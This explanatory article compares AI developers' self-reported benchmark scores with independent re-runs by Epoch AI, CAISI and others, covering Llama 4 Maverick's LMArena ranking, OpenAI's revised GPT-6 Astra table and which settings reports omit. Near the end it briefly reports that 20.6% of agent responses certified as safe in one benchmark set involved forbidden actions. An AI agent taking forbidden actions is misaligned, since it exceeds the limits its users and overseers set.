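Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. An "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement called it, ranked second on LMArena with a rating of 1417. The wording was easy to miss, and Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first attributed the ranking to the released model before adding a correction. LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

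In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also announced a change to its rules and the release of more than 2,000 of the contests for public review. Meta said that it often experiments with different versions of its models, and denied artificially raising the scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" benchmark results.

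The votes for the experimental version were real, so the rating was correct for the model LMArena tested. As with o3, people then applied the rating to a different model with almost the same name. Meta had more control over the confusion than OpenAI did in December 2024, because Meta published the rating and released the other model at the same time.

### Re-runs that confirmed the reported scores

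Epoch AI's comparison for the science questions of GPQA-Diamond found no significant discrepancy for any company. It covers each company's best model for which Epoch AI had a result of its own:

| Model | Company's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
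| Qwen3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |

Epoch AI used a third party's figure for an eighth model, Mistral Large, because it had no score from the model's maker. The companies' scores are higher in six of the seven rows, and average 1.1 points higher across all seven. Epoch AI's statistical test could easily miss an exaggeration of that size, because it allows for luck in the choice of questions even though both testers used the same 198.

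The table shows gaps of 0.4 points for Alibaba and 2.8 for Meta, so Alibaba's disputed ARC-AGI score and Meta's disputed LMArena score were not part of a general habit of inventing numbers. A company can report one benchmark accurately and another badly in the same year, so its reputation is not a good reason to skip checking a score.

In 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took this sort of check further. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) ran the weights on its own rented machines with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score, to make sure that its set-up had no errors. Only then did it compare the model with others:

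| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (software, hidden) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek's report rated V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. They disagree mainly because DeepSeek left out the last three benchmarks in the table.

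CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing to combine its results. Each AI model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI then expressed ability on a scale like LMArena's, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 got 800 and Opus 4.6 got 999, so Opus had about three times DeepSeek's odds. On a task that Opus solves three-quarters of the time, DeepSeek should succeed just under half the time.

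Two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst use hidden tasks, so contamination of the public ones could explain part of the pattern. Re-running GPQA can't rule this out, because it uses the same public questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to check more directly by scoring base models (models before their final training) with and without test questions that seem to have leaked. Its loosest criterion for a leak requires only the question to match, and its strictest requires the answer to match too. It concludes that contamination has worsened sharply and now affects base models too. However, DeepSeek V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the model may simply have been weaker at computer security and abstract puzzles than at science and mathematics.

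CAISI is a US agency that compares Chinese and American models, so it might welcome an American lead. It reduced the room for bias by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results.

CAISI got a similar result in July with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the reported scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. It did not confirm Z.ai's broader claim that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's hidden test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a difference of more than three standard errors.

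### How large the gap is on average

The broadest direct measurement is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a research fellow in the AI safety programme SPAR. It compares 194 pairs of scores, one from the developer and one from an independent tester, for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese companies.

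The 5 points don't measure how much companies exaggerate, because some of the difference must come from different set-ups. A company knows how to get the best from its own model, while an outsider usually tests every model in the same way. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and judged whether the two test set-ups were comparable when the sources gave too little detail. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of the results they examined omitted the temperature setting and 95.6% omitted the limit on answer length. Donahue also lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which model versions it selected.

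The average gap is a poor predictor of any single gap, because the confidence interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. By that standard, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's 9-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 and Poetiq's 7-point drop on ARC-AGI-2 were ordinary, even though both systems moved from public to hidden tasks, which should widen the gap. Qwen3's 31-point gap would be far from the average on any benchmark.

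Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than their 5% threshold, in either direction, in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. Among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%. The threshold also does not account for chance, so the 51.9% is not a failure rate.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) found only 12 discussions of benchmarks in its sample from Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. About half concerned reported scores that users couldn't reproduce. People who run into problems are also more likely to write about them.

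A re-run can also show that a reported score was too low. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt by Chandak and colleagues (2025) to replicate seven papers that reported better reasoning from reinforcement learning. The improvements disappeared because the papers had significantly underreported how well the models did before the training. A company could similarly underreport its rivals' scores when it tests their models for a comparison table.

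### A launch post with changing scores

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 gave outsiders an unusual view of how such tables come about. OpenAI published the post, withdrew it and published it again some hours later, and web archives kept the different versions. Forlini compared them for the magazine *Fortune*:

| Score in OpenAI's post | First version | Later that day | 4 September |
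|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (computer security) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. It was considering returning to 5.5% on ExploitBench, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The changes also helped Anthropic, two of whose models gained about 2 points each on a health benchmark.

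The FrontierMath scores, including Astra's 97.6%, are all consistent with a test of 41 problems. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% would then mean that it solved 32 problems instead of 36. With so few problems, a score of 83% has a standard error of about 6 points, so even a correct table would not have been enough to rank Sol and Fable 5.1.

The post also stated that each score was the highest achieved at any reasoning effort. If six settings are equally good and each score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the highest of the six scores will typically be about 2.5 points above the true average. Reporting the maximum is honest as long as the company discloses it, but an outsider who runs one setting once should expect a lower score.

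### What a score report has to state

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests, because the reports leave out how the companies ran them. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues checked whether each report gave the basic settings. The outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them on average and the developers 0.0%. The re-runs show which details affect a score enough to matter:

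- The exact version of the model, whether customers can use it, and whose servers ran it. On a chart from Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduces, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 80% on a mathematics test through Amazon and 93.3% through eight other hosts. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks instead, and in Anthropic's coding software only a separate log entry recorded the switch, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.
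- The version of the benchmark and the number of tasks attempted. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and scores rose for all models, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. Old and new scores are therefore not comparable. OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. If the missing 23 had counted as wrong, a score of 70% would have become 66.8%.
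- The prompt, reasoning effort and limits on length. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.
- The harness, its tools and its budget. Epoch AI reports that a change of harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the twelve fully specified the harness, mainly because they pointed to software packages that can change without a change of name. None gave the cost either.
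- The scoring rule and the treatment of failed runs. One program gave Meta's LLaMA-65B 63.7% on MMLU and another gave the same weights 48.8%, according to Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*. They also examined 50 popular software packages for testing and training AI agents, and none reported the number of failed runs beside the score.
- The number of runs, the standard error and the rule for choosing among results.
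- A dated note of every later change. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Forlini that he would like this to become standard practice, so that researchers can interpret revised scores.

These details let someone repeat a test, but repeating it may cost thousands of dollars, and the company may have withdrawn the model. Masters and colleagues argue that developers should publish the complete record of each run, including the model's actions, the results and any failures. Anyone could then apply a different scoring rule without running the model again. When they rescored existing records from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning work, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. Researchers can also use the records to check for things the original testers did not look for. In one published set, 20.6% of the responses that the benchmark had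 certified as safe came with forbidden actions.

A company can't publish such records for hidden tasks without revealing the tasks. Instead, an outside tester has to keep the records and let a few trusted people inspect them. The company can still publish its settings.

Readers can look for an independent score for the same version of the model and check which common benchmarks the company left out of its table. Without an independent score, the company's figure is still a rough indication, but a lead of 3 or 4 points over a rival is too small to rely on when each company has tested its own model in its own way.
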